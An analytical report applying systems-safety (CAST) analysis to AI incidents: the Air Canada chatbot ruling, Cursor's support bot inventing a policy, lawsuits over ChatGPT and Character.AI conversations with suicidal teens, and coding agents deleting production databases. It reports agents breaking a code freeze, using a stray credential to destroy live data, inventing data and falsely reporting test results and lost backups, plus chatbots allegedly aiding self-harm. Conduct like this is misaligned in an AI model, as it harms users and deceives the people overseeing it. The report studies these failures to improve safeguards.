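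The decision does not establish how the chatbot worked. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it, and Rivers described chatbots only in general terms, as automated systems that respond to what a person types. Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An Air Canada spokesperson later told *National*, the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, that the airline's bot predated generative AI (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*).

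The case is about how a company controls the information it publishes, and an analyst should not count it among language-model failures. Many retellings nevertheless treat it as an AI *hallucination*, a false but plausible statement generated by a language model. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) relays a security executive's description of the case as an AI chatbot citing a refund policy that didn't exist. The full title of the law firm Manatt's summary, *AI Gone Wild*, includes the word "fabricated". No public evidence supports either description.

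The chatbot's answer may have been out of date. CTV News' *What do Canadian airlines offer in terms of bereavement fares*, an undated older guide, lists Air Canada as offering refunds after travel on international flights if passengers applied within 90 days of the death. A copy of an older policy in a thread on the travel forum FlyerTalk, *What are AC's rules on Bereavement Fares?*, has the same deadline. A passenger on that forum, JB0591 (2017), thanked the airline in *Bereavement Fare* for applying the policy after a trip. Air Canada also has a related rule, its *Refund Policy in Case of Death*, which gives claimants 90 days from the return date on the ticket.

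None of these rules exactly matches the chatbot's answer, which counted the 90 days from the date of the ticket. Still, it seems more likely that someone wrote the answer from an old or related rule than that the software made it up. If so, the failure resembles Grok's in July 2025, which also came from outdated text.

### Who controlled the policy text

The loss is the money Moffatt paid because of the wrong answer. The hazard is that Air Canada gives passengers rules it will not honor. The missing safety constraint is that Air Canada must state the same policy on every channel at any given time.

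The tribunal named no departments in its decision, so the roles below are inferred from work that somebody must have done. One team may have held several of these roles, and an outside vendor may have run the chatbot.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback it needed | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner | Set the rule, notify every channel of changes | A list of all the places that state the rule, reports of disputed refunds | A rule against requests after travel, with no date of adoption |
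| Web content team | Edit the policy page | Notices of changes | The page gave the airline's rule |
| Chatbot owner or vendor | Write or correct answers, withdraw a topic | Notices of changes, chat logs, comparisons with the page | The answer contradicted the page it linked to |
| Customer-service staff | Quote fares, grant or refuse refunds, report errors | The policy, customers' accounts of what they had read | Staff acknowledged the error but did not grant the refund |
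| Customer | Book, apply for a refund | Consistent information from all channels | Moffatt acted on the chatbot's answer |

Whoever added the link knew that the page existed. Comparing the two texts would have taken a minute, either when someone wrote the answer or when someone changed the policy. It is unclear whether anyone was responsible for doing this. If the policy did change, both the web team and the chatbot's owner would have needed to know, but perhaps only the web team did.

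The most direct remedy is to store the rule once and have both the page and the chatbot display it from there. An error in the stored text would then appear in both places, but staff could correct it with one edit. If Air Canada prefers a short summary in the chat to a full page of conditions, that summary can stop matching the policy over time. The policy owner should therefore approve the summary, and a change to the rule should not take effect until the owner of each channel has confirmed the new wording.

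The phone call was another chance to prevent the loss. Air Canada's current policy page, *Bereavement travel*, requires passengers to request the fare by phone. If that was also the procedure in 2022, Moffatt reached the right people before buying anything. An investigator would want the recording of the call and the instructions agents had for such calls. An agent who thinks a caller only wants a price has little reason to mention a deadline. A script that ended with an offer to book at the reduced fare would have made the chatbot's mistake harmless.

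### After staff saw the screenshot

On February 5, 2023, Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

This worked reasonably well as a way of reporting a faulty text, but it did nothing for the customer who had found the fault. Air Canada now knew it had misinformed Moffatt, and it still applied the policy as written. The airline told the tribunal it had provided a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. The representative may have had no authority to make an exception, or may have asked a manager who refused. A second constraint was therefore missing: when a channel has stated the wrong rule, someone must be able to compensate customers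 for losses they suffered by relying on it.

Rivers did not discuss whether Moffatt had applied in time for the flight home. Moffatt applied on November 17 and that flight left on November 18, so the request came before the travel, as the airline's rule required. If staff had read the application at once, they might have been able to grant half of the reduction under their own policy and warn Moffatt about the other half. The decision does not show when anyone read the application. It is also unclear whether Moffatt mentioned the chatbot in the emails of December 2022. If so, the wrong answer may have stayed online for two months after staff first heard of it.

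### Liability and causes

A tribunal decides who must pay, while CAST is used to find out why the controls allowed the loss, so a fact can matter for one purpose and not the other. Rivers wrote that it "makes no difference" whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot. That is right for liability, since Air Canada is responsible for both. But the page was correct and the chatbot was wrong, probably because of how the airline maintained each of them, so the difference is central to a CAST analysis.

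Legal findings can also rest on missing evidence in a way that causal findings can't. The tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", although it had no evidence of what the airline had done to check the chatbot. On the fare, the tribunal drew an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that a party has withheld evidence because the evidence would hurt its case. Air Canada offered no figure, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's $380. This is a fair way to settle a dispute with a company that holds all the records, but an analyst can't tell from Air Canada's silence whether it never tested the chatbot, tested it badly, or tested it well before the policy changed, and each would need a different remedy.

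The record leaves these CAST questions unanswered:

- What software was the chatbot, and who wrote the answer?
- Had the policy changed since then, and who knew about the change?
- Did anyone compare the chatbot's answers with the website, or read its conversations?
- How many other passengers received the same answer?
- Who could approve an exception, and why did Air Canada contest such a small claim?
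- Did the airline correct the chatbot, and did it check the answers on other subjects?

The tribunal can, within limits, order a party to do something or stop doing something, but here it ordered only a payment. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a later legal commentary, argues that holding businesses responsible for their chatbots' promises gives them a reason to invest in oversight. It probably does, though $812 is very little to an airline, and the bad publicity may have been the stronger incentive. Air Canada could not learn which control to fix from either the payment or the publicity.

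A similar case about a language model could produce a fuller record. Lawyers interviewed by National expect a company in Air Canada's position to bring the AI developer into the case, and they expect the developer to blame how its customer had trained the system. Each side would then have a motive to produce documents about the other's testing. The documents would be selective, but they could show how the companies had divided the work.

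### A support bot that invented a policy

In April 2025, Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, began logging some customers out when they switched between computers. Those who wrote to support received an email from "Sam", which eWeek quotes as stating that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy. Cofounder Michael Truell apologized on Reddit and confirmed that the reply came from an AI support bot. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the logouts appear to have been caused by a *race condition*, a bug in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish. On slow connections, it created unwanted sessions.

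Goldman reports that users cancelled their subscriptions. Even less is publicly known about the bot's design than about the design of Air Canada's chatbot. The AI Incident Database lists the developer of the language model as unknown in its entry for *Incident 1039*, and Anysphere has not published the bot's instructions.

Air Canada could have found its error by comparing the chatbot's answer with its refund policy. Anysphere could not have done the same, because its bot made up a rule on a subject the company had no policy for. The constraint therefore has to go beyond consistency with existing policy and require that a support bot not state any rule the company has not adopted. A check on the bot's replies has to catch claims that match nothing in the official policy as well as claims that contradict it.

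The false answer also interfered with feedback. Software companies learn about bugs partly through customer support, but here the bot described a bug as "expected behavior", so a customer who believed it had no reason to report a fault. Users worked out that something was wrong by comparing their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers.

Varying output makes such errors harder to find. If Air Canada's chatbot used fixed answers, one test question would have revealed the mistake, and one edit would have removed it for everyone. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that a language model states a false rule in 2% of conversations on a subject. A company that runs 50 test conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing no error, but about 20 of every 1,000 customers who ask will receive the false rule. Several customers received Cursor's invented policy, but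 nobody outside the company knows how many asked and got a correct answer. To find out, Anysphere would need a record of every reply.

Truell announced that Cursor would label AI replies to support emails, and said that the developer who raised the issue had received a refund. A label is honest and may lead customers to check an answer that sounds odd, but it does not make the bot less likely to state a false policy. It could also weaken a customer's legal claim. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer, told National that a court might doubt whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI that the customer knows to be unreliable. Anysphere would then face less risk of having to pay for the bot's mistakes.

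## Court records and transcripts: harm that builds up over long conversations

The false policy stated by Cursor's support bot was visible in a single email, but other harms develop over months. Families have sued OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, over suicides and psychological harm that they attribute to long use of chatbots. Their filings quote the conversations at length, but lawyers chose the excerpts to win a case, and no court has yet decided whether the central allegations are true. The analysis below is a reconstruction from court filings and company statements.

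### The two accounts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, a filing by the family's law firm, Raine's parents allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts within a few months. They allege that it later gave him information about methods, offered to draft a note and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family. (He died two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update, so that update played no part, though he had used earlier versions of the same model.)

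OpenAI's moderation software estimates how likely a message or image is to contain material such as self-harm. According to the parents, it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number rose from two or three a week in December to over 20 a week in April. Yet an image Adam uploaded on the night he died, which the parents consider plain evidence of danger, scored 0%. An investigator would need to find out whether OpenAI had these scores at the time. If the lawyers produced them later by running the chats through the same software, the scores show only what OpenAI could have known.

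OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer to the lawsuit, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse, because Adam had no parental permission and the company's rules forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

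These arguments may matter a great deal for liability but matter less for CAST. A user's earlier illness is one of the worst-case conditions a safety constraint has to allow for, because a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach people already at risk. A rule about parental permission is also a weak control if nobody checks whether users follow it, and the parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age.

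In the same filing that cites the more than 100 referrals, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people who ignored him. If both statements are accurate, ChatGPT repeated one control action, the referral, more than 100 times while the conversation contained evidence that it wasn't working.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected chats without enough context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it wrote that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed. With the full text, an analyst could check whether the referrals became rarer or more routine over the months, but the transcripts would not show who at OpenAI decided how its software should respond to a flag.

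### Character.AI and the later lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in 2024. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* summarizes the allegation that he began using the app in April 2023 and that his mental health severely declined soon after.

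In *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) say the transcripts contain no explicit instructions to self-harm. Setzer had written that he wanted to leave this world to be with the character. When he later asked about coming "home", the chatbot affectionately encouraged him. A filter that checked only the later exchange would not have flagged it.

Character Technologies, the chatbot's developer, argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue, saying she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech" (quoted in FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. An analyst can use a similar distinction, because people at the company decided how the app worked but did not write its individual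 replies.

The case will probably reveal little more about those decisions. Nolan (2026) reports an agreement in principle to settle several such suits in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. A settlement usually ends the process that would have forced a company to hand over internal records.

The ChatGPT cases may produce more evidence. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated February 3, coordinated 12 of them, including Raine, and paused them until a trial judge took over. The court left out a thirteenth for the time being, which may explain the Wall Street Journal's count of 13. The lawyers who asked for coordination expected to examine terabytes of data and question numerous witnesses. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists reinforcing delusions among the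 alleged harms, so the cases are not only about suicide.

More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private complaints in the same week as the eight states' suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had sued earlier, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims, and each could order OpenAI to produce records.

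### Where the list of events begins

CAST starts from a bounded loss, such as a death, but a conversation that lasted seven months has no obvious first event. Which event the analyst treats as the first affects which controls they examine.

| Starting point in Raine | What the analyst would examine |
|---|---|
| Years before Adam used ChatGPT, as in OpenAI's answer | His earlier risk factors and the help available to him |
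| May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o | Testing, launch pressure and the rules for the model |
| September 2024, when he began using ChatGPT regularly | How a homework tool became a confidant |
| December 2024, when there were two or three flagged messages a week | What OpenAI's software and staff did with the flags |
| The last conversation | The final replies |

Each side in the lawsuit starts the timeline at the point that suits its case. CAST doesn't require a single starting point, because it uses the list of events only to raise questions. An analyst can start separately for each controller, at the point when it first had information it could have acted on. For OpenAI's monitoring, that was December 2024 at the latest, if the scores existed then. For the launch decision, it was the months before May 2024.

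### Defining a hazard over a whole conversation

Some of the alleged replies in Raine would be hazardous on their own, such as those that gave a suicidal teenager information about methods. An analyst can record each of these as an unsafe control action, however long the conversation was. The parents also allege almost four hours of use a day by March, growing reliance on ChatGPT and withdrawal from other people, none of which is visible in any one message.

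When harm builds up over long conversations, the hazard has to describe the conversation and the person together. One possible wording is that ChatGPT remains the main confidant of someone whose risk of suicide is growing, while nobody who could help knows about it. Software cannot observe the user's mind, and two people could type the same words with only one of them in danger, so the safety constraint has to refer to signs that appear in the conversation. As those signs accumulate, the product must respond more cautiously and try to bring in another person.

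The control action also needs to cover more than a single reply, because support can become unsafe by going on too long. A sympathetic reply late in the evening may be right, but the two-hundredth, at 3 a.m., may keep a person from sleeping or phoning a friend, even though its wording is no worse. Treating the whole supportive exchange as the control action lets the analyst examine its duration.

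But stopping early can also be unsafe. A fixed time limit would be a poor remedy because it might end the conversation just after a person has disclosed suicidal thoughts. It seems better to change what the product does as the conversation goes on, for instance by having it ask again who else knows about these thoughts.

### Gradual migration toward risk

STAMP already has an account of harm that builds up slowly. Leveson, drawing on the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, holds that organizations under pressure tend to migrate toward higher risk. Each change looks reasonable compared with the last, and as long as no accident happens, people assume the smaller safety margin is enough.

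Something similar can happen within one conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly mention a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training may "degrade", although a conversation does not change the model's weights. A plausible mechanism is that each reply becomes part of the model's next input, so one slightly too accommodating reply makes another more likely.

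The comparison with organizations is only partly apt. Commercial pressure on a chatbot acts mainly through training and product design, before the conversation begins. An organization that drifts for years may meet an auditor or a new manager who remembers how things used to be, but a private conversation has no one in that role. A new chat can largely return the model to its starting point, apart from what memory carries over, but the user's state of mind carries over too. Migration describes well what goes wrong in a long dialogue, but the usual organizational remedies, such as periodic audits, would come too late to help the person in it.

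The concept applies more directly to OpenAI. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, that OpenAI told the model in May 2024 to let users feel heard and not to quit the conversation, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and asked only for "extra care". OpenAI says instead that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. There are good reasons to prefer empathy to a flat refusal, which can leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But if the parents' account is right, each step made safety depend more on the model's judgment in long conversations, where its safeguards were weakest.

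### Which controller could see more than one message

An analyst should next ask how much of the conversation each part of the control structure could observe. The table combines the parents' allegations with OpenAI's August 2025 description of its safeguards. That description came four months after Adam's death, so some of those safeguards may not have existed while he was using ChatGPT.

| Component | What it could observe | What it could do |
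|---|---|---|
| Moderation software | One message or image at a time | Block some replies |
| Model | The current conversation and details saved in memory | Refuse, suggest a hotline, change its tone |
| Break reminder | The length of a session | Suggest a break |
| Human reviewers | Conversations flagged for planned harm to others | Ban accounts, refer some cases to the police |
| Usage records | Hours and times of use across sessions | Nothing, as far as public records show |
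| Parents | Nothing through ChatGPT | Talk to their child, find help |

In this reconstruction, the model was the only component that had the content of a whole conversation and could respond to it, but its safeguards weakened as the conversation grew. OpenAI described human review for threats to others but no similar review for self-harm, and it did not refer self-harm cases to the police for privacy reasons. Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI had technology that could analyze whole conversations for signs of a crisis but did not use it to do so.

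A filter that scores each message separately can miss risk that builds up over a conversation. Suppose that in a hypothetical conversation of 200 messages, the software gives each message a risk score of 0.3 and raises an alarm at 0.5. It will never raise an alarm, however long the conversation continues at that level. Now suppose the software keeps a running total instead, adding each message's score minus 0.1, an allowance for ordinary sad talk, and never letting the total fall below zero. Each message then adds 0.2, so the total reaches an alarm level of 4 at the twentieth message.

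A running total can also mislead, because a student discussing a bleak novel could produce the same scores, and 200 ambiguous messages are not 200 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a million long conversations involve a real crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. An alarm from this detector might justify a careful question or a calmer reply from the model, but it would hardly justify sending the police.

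Whether an alarm goes off can also depend on what it measures. The parents allege that Adam's chats with ChatGPT rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, the 20 or so flagged each week were about 1% of the total. A weekly count of flagged messages would have shown roughly an eightfold rise since December, but an alarm based on their share of all messages might not have gone off, because his overall use had grown about as fast.

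### Tests of long conversations and of escalation

Much of the earlier testing used single questions. Fortune (2025) describes a study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, in which the researchers acknowledged that they had not tested extended exchanges. Edelson PC criticizes OpenAI for the same limitation, citing the company's document on GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on safely handling requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of dialogue. The difference measures the effect of length only if the two sets of questions were equally hard.

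OpenAI has since reported better results. According to The Decoder, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of suicide-related responses that met OpenAI's standards from 77% to 91%, and the company said the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI reported that new training and safeguards had improved safe responses by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. A rate above 95% cannot rise by half, so the 2026 tests must have been different and probably harder. OpenAI gave no starting rate for these tests, so the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

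Park and colleagues tested GAUGE, a detector that runs while a model writes. At each step, it reads the probabilities the model assigns to a list of emotional words. It then compares the average pattern with one learned from dialogues that people had labeled safe or harmful. Using a small open model from Meta, GAUGE ranked a harmful dialogue above a safe one about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, and 50% for guessing.

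On 299 prompts from a child-safety test, GAUGE missed 18 and Llama Guard missed 291. All 299 were harmful, so a detector that blocked everything would have missed none. Park and colleagues also concede that GAUGE may flag a supportive reply as dangerous because it acknowledges despair. They designed GAUGE to find hidden escalation, but it scores the text of one response at a time, and their experiments don't show whether it would detect a change over 200 messages.

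### Changes since the lawsuits

Soon after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls and send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The parental controls, released in September 2025, can alert parents when the software detects signs of distress. OpenAI (2025) also described a system to estimate users' ages and move those under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with more protections. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive similar alerts.

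In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", the most relevant change for a conversation-level hazard. A separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. This gives the control structure a safety record that spans several sessions. In OpenAI's tests across conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors, and a false note could make ChatGPT treat someone as a danger for no reason. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary chats.

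Unlike the summaries, parental alerts and trusted contacts bring in a person from outside the conversation. They depend on someone having set them up, the software recognizing distress, and the person contacted responding well. They could also lead a teenager who fears a parent's reaction to avoid confiding in ChatGPT or to use another chatbot.

OpenAI's February update reported "encouraging engagement from families" but gave no figures on how many alerts it had sent, how many were false or what parents did next. Its test results measure the model's replies in simulated conversations. To learn whether fewer people come to harm, OpenAI would have to follow up on real alerts, with the families' consent, and let outside researchers examine the results.

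## User accounts: coding agents that deleted production databases

The public record of two databases that coding agents deleted consists mostly of posts by the customers who lost them, whereas the court filings about ChatGPT quote long stretches of conversation. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted about an agent from Replit in July 2025. Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, wrote about an agent in the coding tool Cursor in April 2026. Both men saw the damage first-hand but relied heavily on what the agents wrote about it. The analysis below reconstructs both incidents from public records.

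### Lemkin's nine days with Replit

Replit lets people build an app by describing it to an agent, a practice many people call *vibe coding*. Lemkin was using it to make an app for a database of business contacts. On the eighth day he complained that the agent kept hiding bugs by inventing data and making false reports, including one about a unit test (an automated check of one piece of code). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he later described a database of 4,000 fictional people.

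By July 18 Lemkin had found that the agent had deleted his *production database*, which held the live data, although he had told it to freeze all changes. Fortune reports the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent gave the figures as 1,206 and "1,196+" in a reply quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025), so even the size of the loss may rest on the agent's count.

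The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and on July 19 he reported that it had worked. The next day he asked for another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds.

Lemkin was complaining about the invented data before he posted about the deletion, so the invented data needs its own explanation. Some retellings instead treat it as a cover-up of the deletion.

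### A freeze that existed only in the chat

The losses are the data, which turned out to be recoverable, and the time Lemkin spent on it. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) questions whether a project only days old should be called "production". But the hazard, that an agent doing development work can destroy live data, would be the same at a busy company. The constraint is that the agent must not change live data without the user's explicit approval. If data is lost, the user must be able to restore it and must know how.

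| Part of the control structure | What it could do | Its state in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model supplier | Train and update the Claude models behind the agent | No public record of what it knew |
| Replit, the operator | Choose the agent's tools, set up databases, provide rollback | Gave each app a single database |
| Agent | Edit code, run database commands | Ran a destructive command during the freeze |
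| Database credentials | Limit what the agent could do to the data | Allowed it to delete live data |
| Development and live environments | Keep experiments away from live data | Shared the one database |
| Backups | Bring back an earlier state | Worked, contrary to the agent's replies |
| Lemkin, the user | Give instructions, approve changes, start a rollback | Relied on instructions and on the agent's account of the damage |

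During a code freeze, nobody at a software company may change the product, and software can enforce this by rejecting changes. Fortune describes Lemkin's freeze as a protective measure, and the agent, in its apology, called it a "protection freeze" designed to prevent this sort of damage. No software enforced this freeze, which consisted of messages to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Replit's architecture made it impossible to enforce a freeze.

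The eleven warnings were text instructions, so they could not block a change, and a twelfth would have had the same limit. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's ability to edit code or write to the database until Lemkin restored it.

### What each controller believed

Lemkin assumed that the preview of his app and the live version used separate databases. This was reasonable, because Replit advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and sells to people who have never managed a database. He also believed the agent about the rollback. The Stack faults him for this, because Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverts database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer, but someone who uses an agent because they don't know about databases will naturally ask the agent first.

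**Replit** knew that apps used the same database for development and live data. Plushcap's *Safe vibe coding*, a summary of a Replit post from before the deletion, lists separate development and live databases among the features the company was introducing. A later announcement, reproduced by PulseAugur, confirms that apps had used one database "until now". An investigator would therefore ask who decided that agents could keep working on live data until the new design was ready, and whether anyone considered a temporary limit.

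Replit had also already built a way to recover the data. Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, describes in *Replit App History* how to return both code and data to an earlier version. The agent had no information about this feature. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, explained that it "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin went to the agent for help, but its process model did not include this control.

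The agent's picture of the situation is much harder to establish. In its replies, the agent claimed that it "panicked" after database queries came back empty. It may instead have been attempting a routine reset. Developers often wipe a test database and refill it, but the same command also destroys live data if both are in one database. On July 20, Lemkin found that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

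### How far Replit's remedies go

Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. He promised a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened" (NDTV, 2025).

Separate databases are the strongest remedy, because they protect live data however the agent interprets an instruction. The feature was in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. A help page, Replit's *Development and production*, now states that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Some routes to live data remain:

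- If the agent deletes a column or table in development, publishing the app applies the deletion to the live database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and asks the user to approve them.
- The restriction covers databases that Replit manages. An app that keeps its live data with another supplier needs its own protection.
- Until June 8, 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion, some copied apps still shared a database with the original.

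Easier restoration matters for the second constraint, but restoring data is less simple than Masad's phrase "one-click restore" suggests. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. Users must select an extra option to restore development data and follow a separate procedure for live data. Keeping these steps separate makes sense, because rolling back a live shop's database would erase any orders placed since the checkpoint. But a frightened user could click "rollback", see the data still missing and conclude that it is permanently lost. Replit has given the agent access to its documentation, which should help, but a business should still practice restoring its data before it needs to.

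Replit's planning-only mode, Plan Mode, lets users discuss an app without changing its code, which Lemkin had wanted to do during the freeze. SaaStr doubts that the mode is a true code freeze, and it is right that the protection ends when the user leaves the mode. An analyst should also find out whether Plan Mode withholds the agent's editing tools or only tells the model not to use them.

These three remedies do little about the invented data and the false test report. If Replit showed users the test runner's output directly, they would not have to rely on the agent's summary of the results.

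### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS had a separate *staging* environment for trying out changes, a control that Lemkin lacked. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work there. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It found a *token*, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to send one request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups stored with it.

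On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The control structure for this case needs to include Railway, the infrastructure supplier, as well as Cursor, which built the agent, and Anthropic, which trained the model. Railway decided what a token could do, how quickly a deletion took effect and where the backups were kept.

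Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete a volume. He wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token had access to the whole account, although narrower types existed. Railway conceded that its setup process did not make the choice obvious. Crane still has a point. A token that could only manage domains could not have deleted the data, but the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to one kind of action.

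Railway gave anyone who deleted a volume in its dashboard 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. That was tolerable while Railway could assume that the programs were scripts engineers had written for a known purpose. Abdelwahab acknowledges that agents strain such assumptions. In Leveson's terms this is asynchronous evolution, because Railway's customers had begun using agents while the deletion command stayed the same.

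PocketOS had weaknesses too. It kept the token in a file the agent could read, and The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticizes Crane for this. Its latest independent backup was also three months old. Crane's beliefs partly explain both weaknesses. He thought the token was harmless, and he had not realized that Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, although Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

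Railway also had disaster backups at another site, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in on Sunday evening and restored the data within an hour, according to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds*. Lemkin and Crane both wrongly believed for a time that their data was gone. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the backups, while Crane faced a dashboard that made the backups look unavailable and a supplier that couldn't tell him whether the data was recoverable.

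Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from programs and to backups, and it promised to make token permissions clearer. The delay is the better fix because it works even when a customer picks the wrong token. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the recovery, so very little is known about Cursor's side of the case. Crane cites Cursor documentation that describes guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems, but nobody has explained whether PocketOS had turned them on, or whether they could recognize a deletion inside an ordinary web request.

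Railway encourages customers to use its own agent, which holds destructive changes for the user to review. In the Railway forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the user johanstivenrengifo reported that this agent had deleted a database's disk after being asked to analyze a connection error. Railway may have added the review step since then. The post apparently predates the PocketOS deletion. If so, Railway already had a warning about almost the same hazard.

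### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Newspapers widely quoted both agents' apologies. Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and rated its severity 95 out of 100. Lemkin had asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze, so his question already included most of what the agent confessed. The software engineer Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin even asked the agent for a groveling letter to Replit's support staff, and argues that forcing a model to admit a mistake is a bad idea.

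A model generates an explanation from the conversation so far, like any other reply. The conversation usually includes the commands the agent ran, so the explanation may describe them correctly, but there is no record of why the model chose them. "I panicked" is what a person might write after such a mistake, and a model trained on human writing can produce it whether or not anything like panic occurred. The agent that gave this explanation was also wrong about the rollback.

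The PocketOS agent's answer is more useful. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had neither read Railway's documentation nor checked whether other environments used the volume. An analyst can treat this as a hypothesis about a flawed process model. Cursor's session log would show whether the agent looked up the volume or opened the documentation, and perhaps what it wrote before sending the request. Text from before the deletion is better evidence than an apology afterward, though it too may not reflect what drove the choice. Repeated trials in a rebuilt environment can test the hypothesis better than more questions to the agent.

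Crane reads the answer as an admission that the agent broke every safety rule it had. One rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule as worded does not cover deleting a disk at a hosting company, though the agent treated it as if it did and Crane accepted that. The apology quotes only part of the agent's instructions, and the full text is needed to understand why they failed. Futurism's *Claude AI deletes company database* also cautions that Crane's account relies on the agent's self-diagnosis and is not fully reliable.

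Apologies also encourage people to stop investigating too early. Even if the agent did guess, that does not explain why a wrong guess could delete a company's live data.

### Checking a user's account against logs

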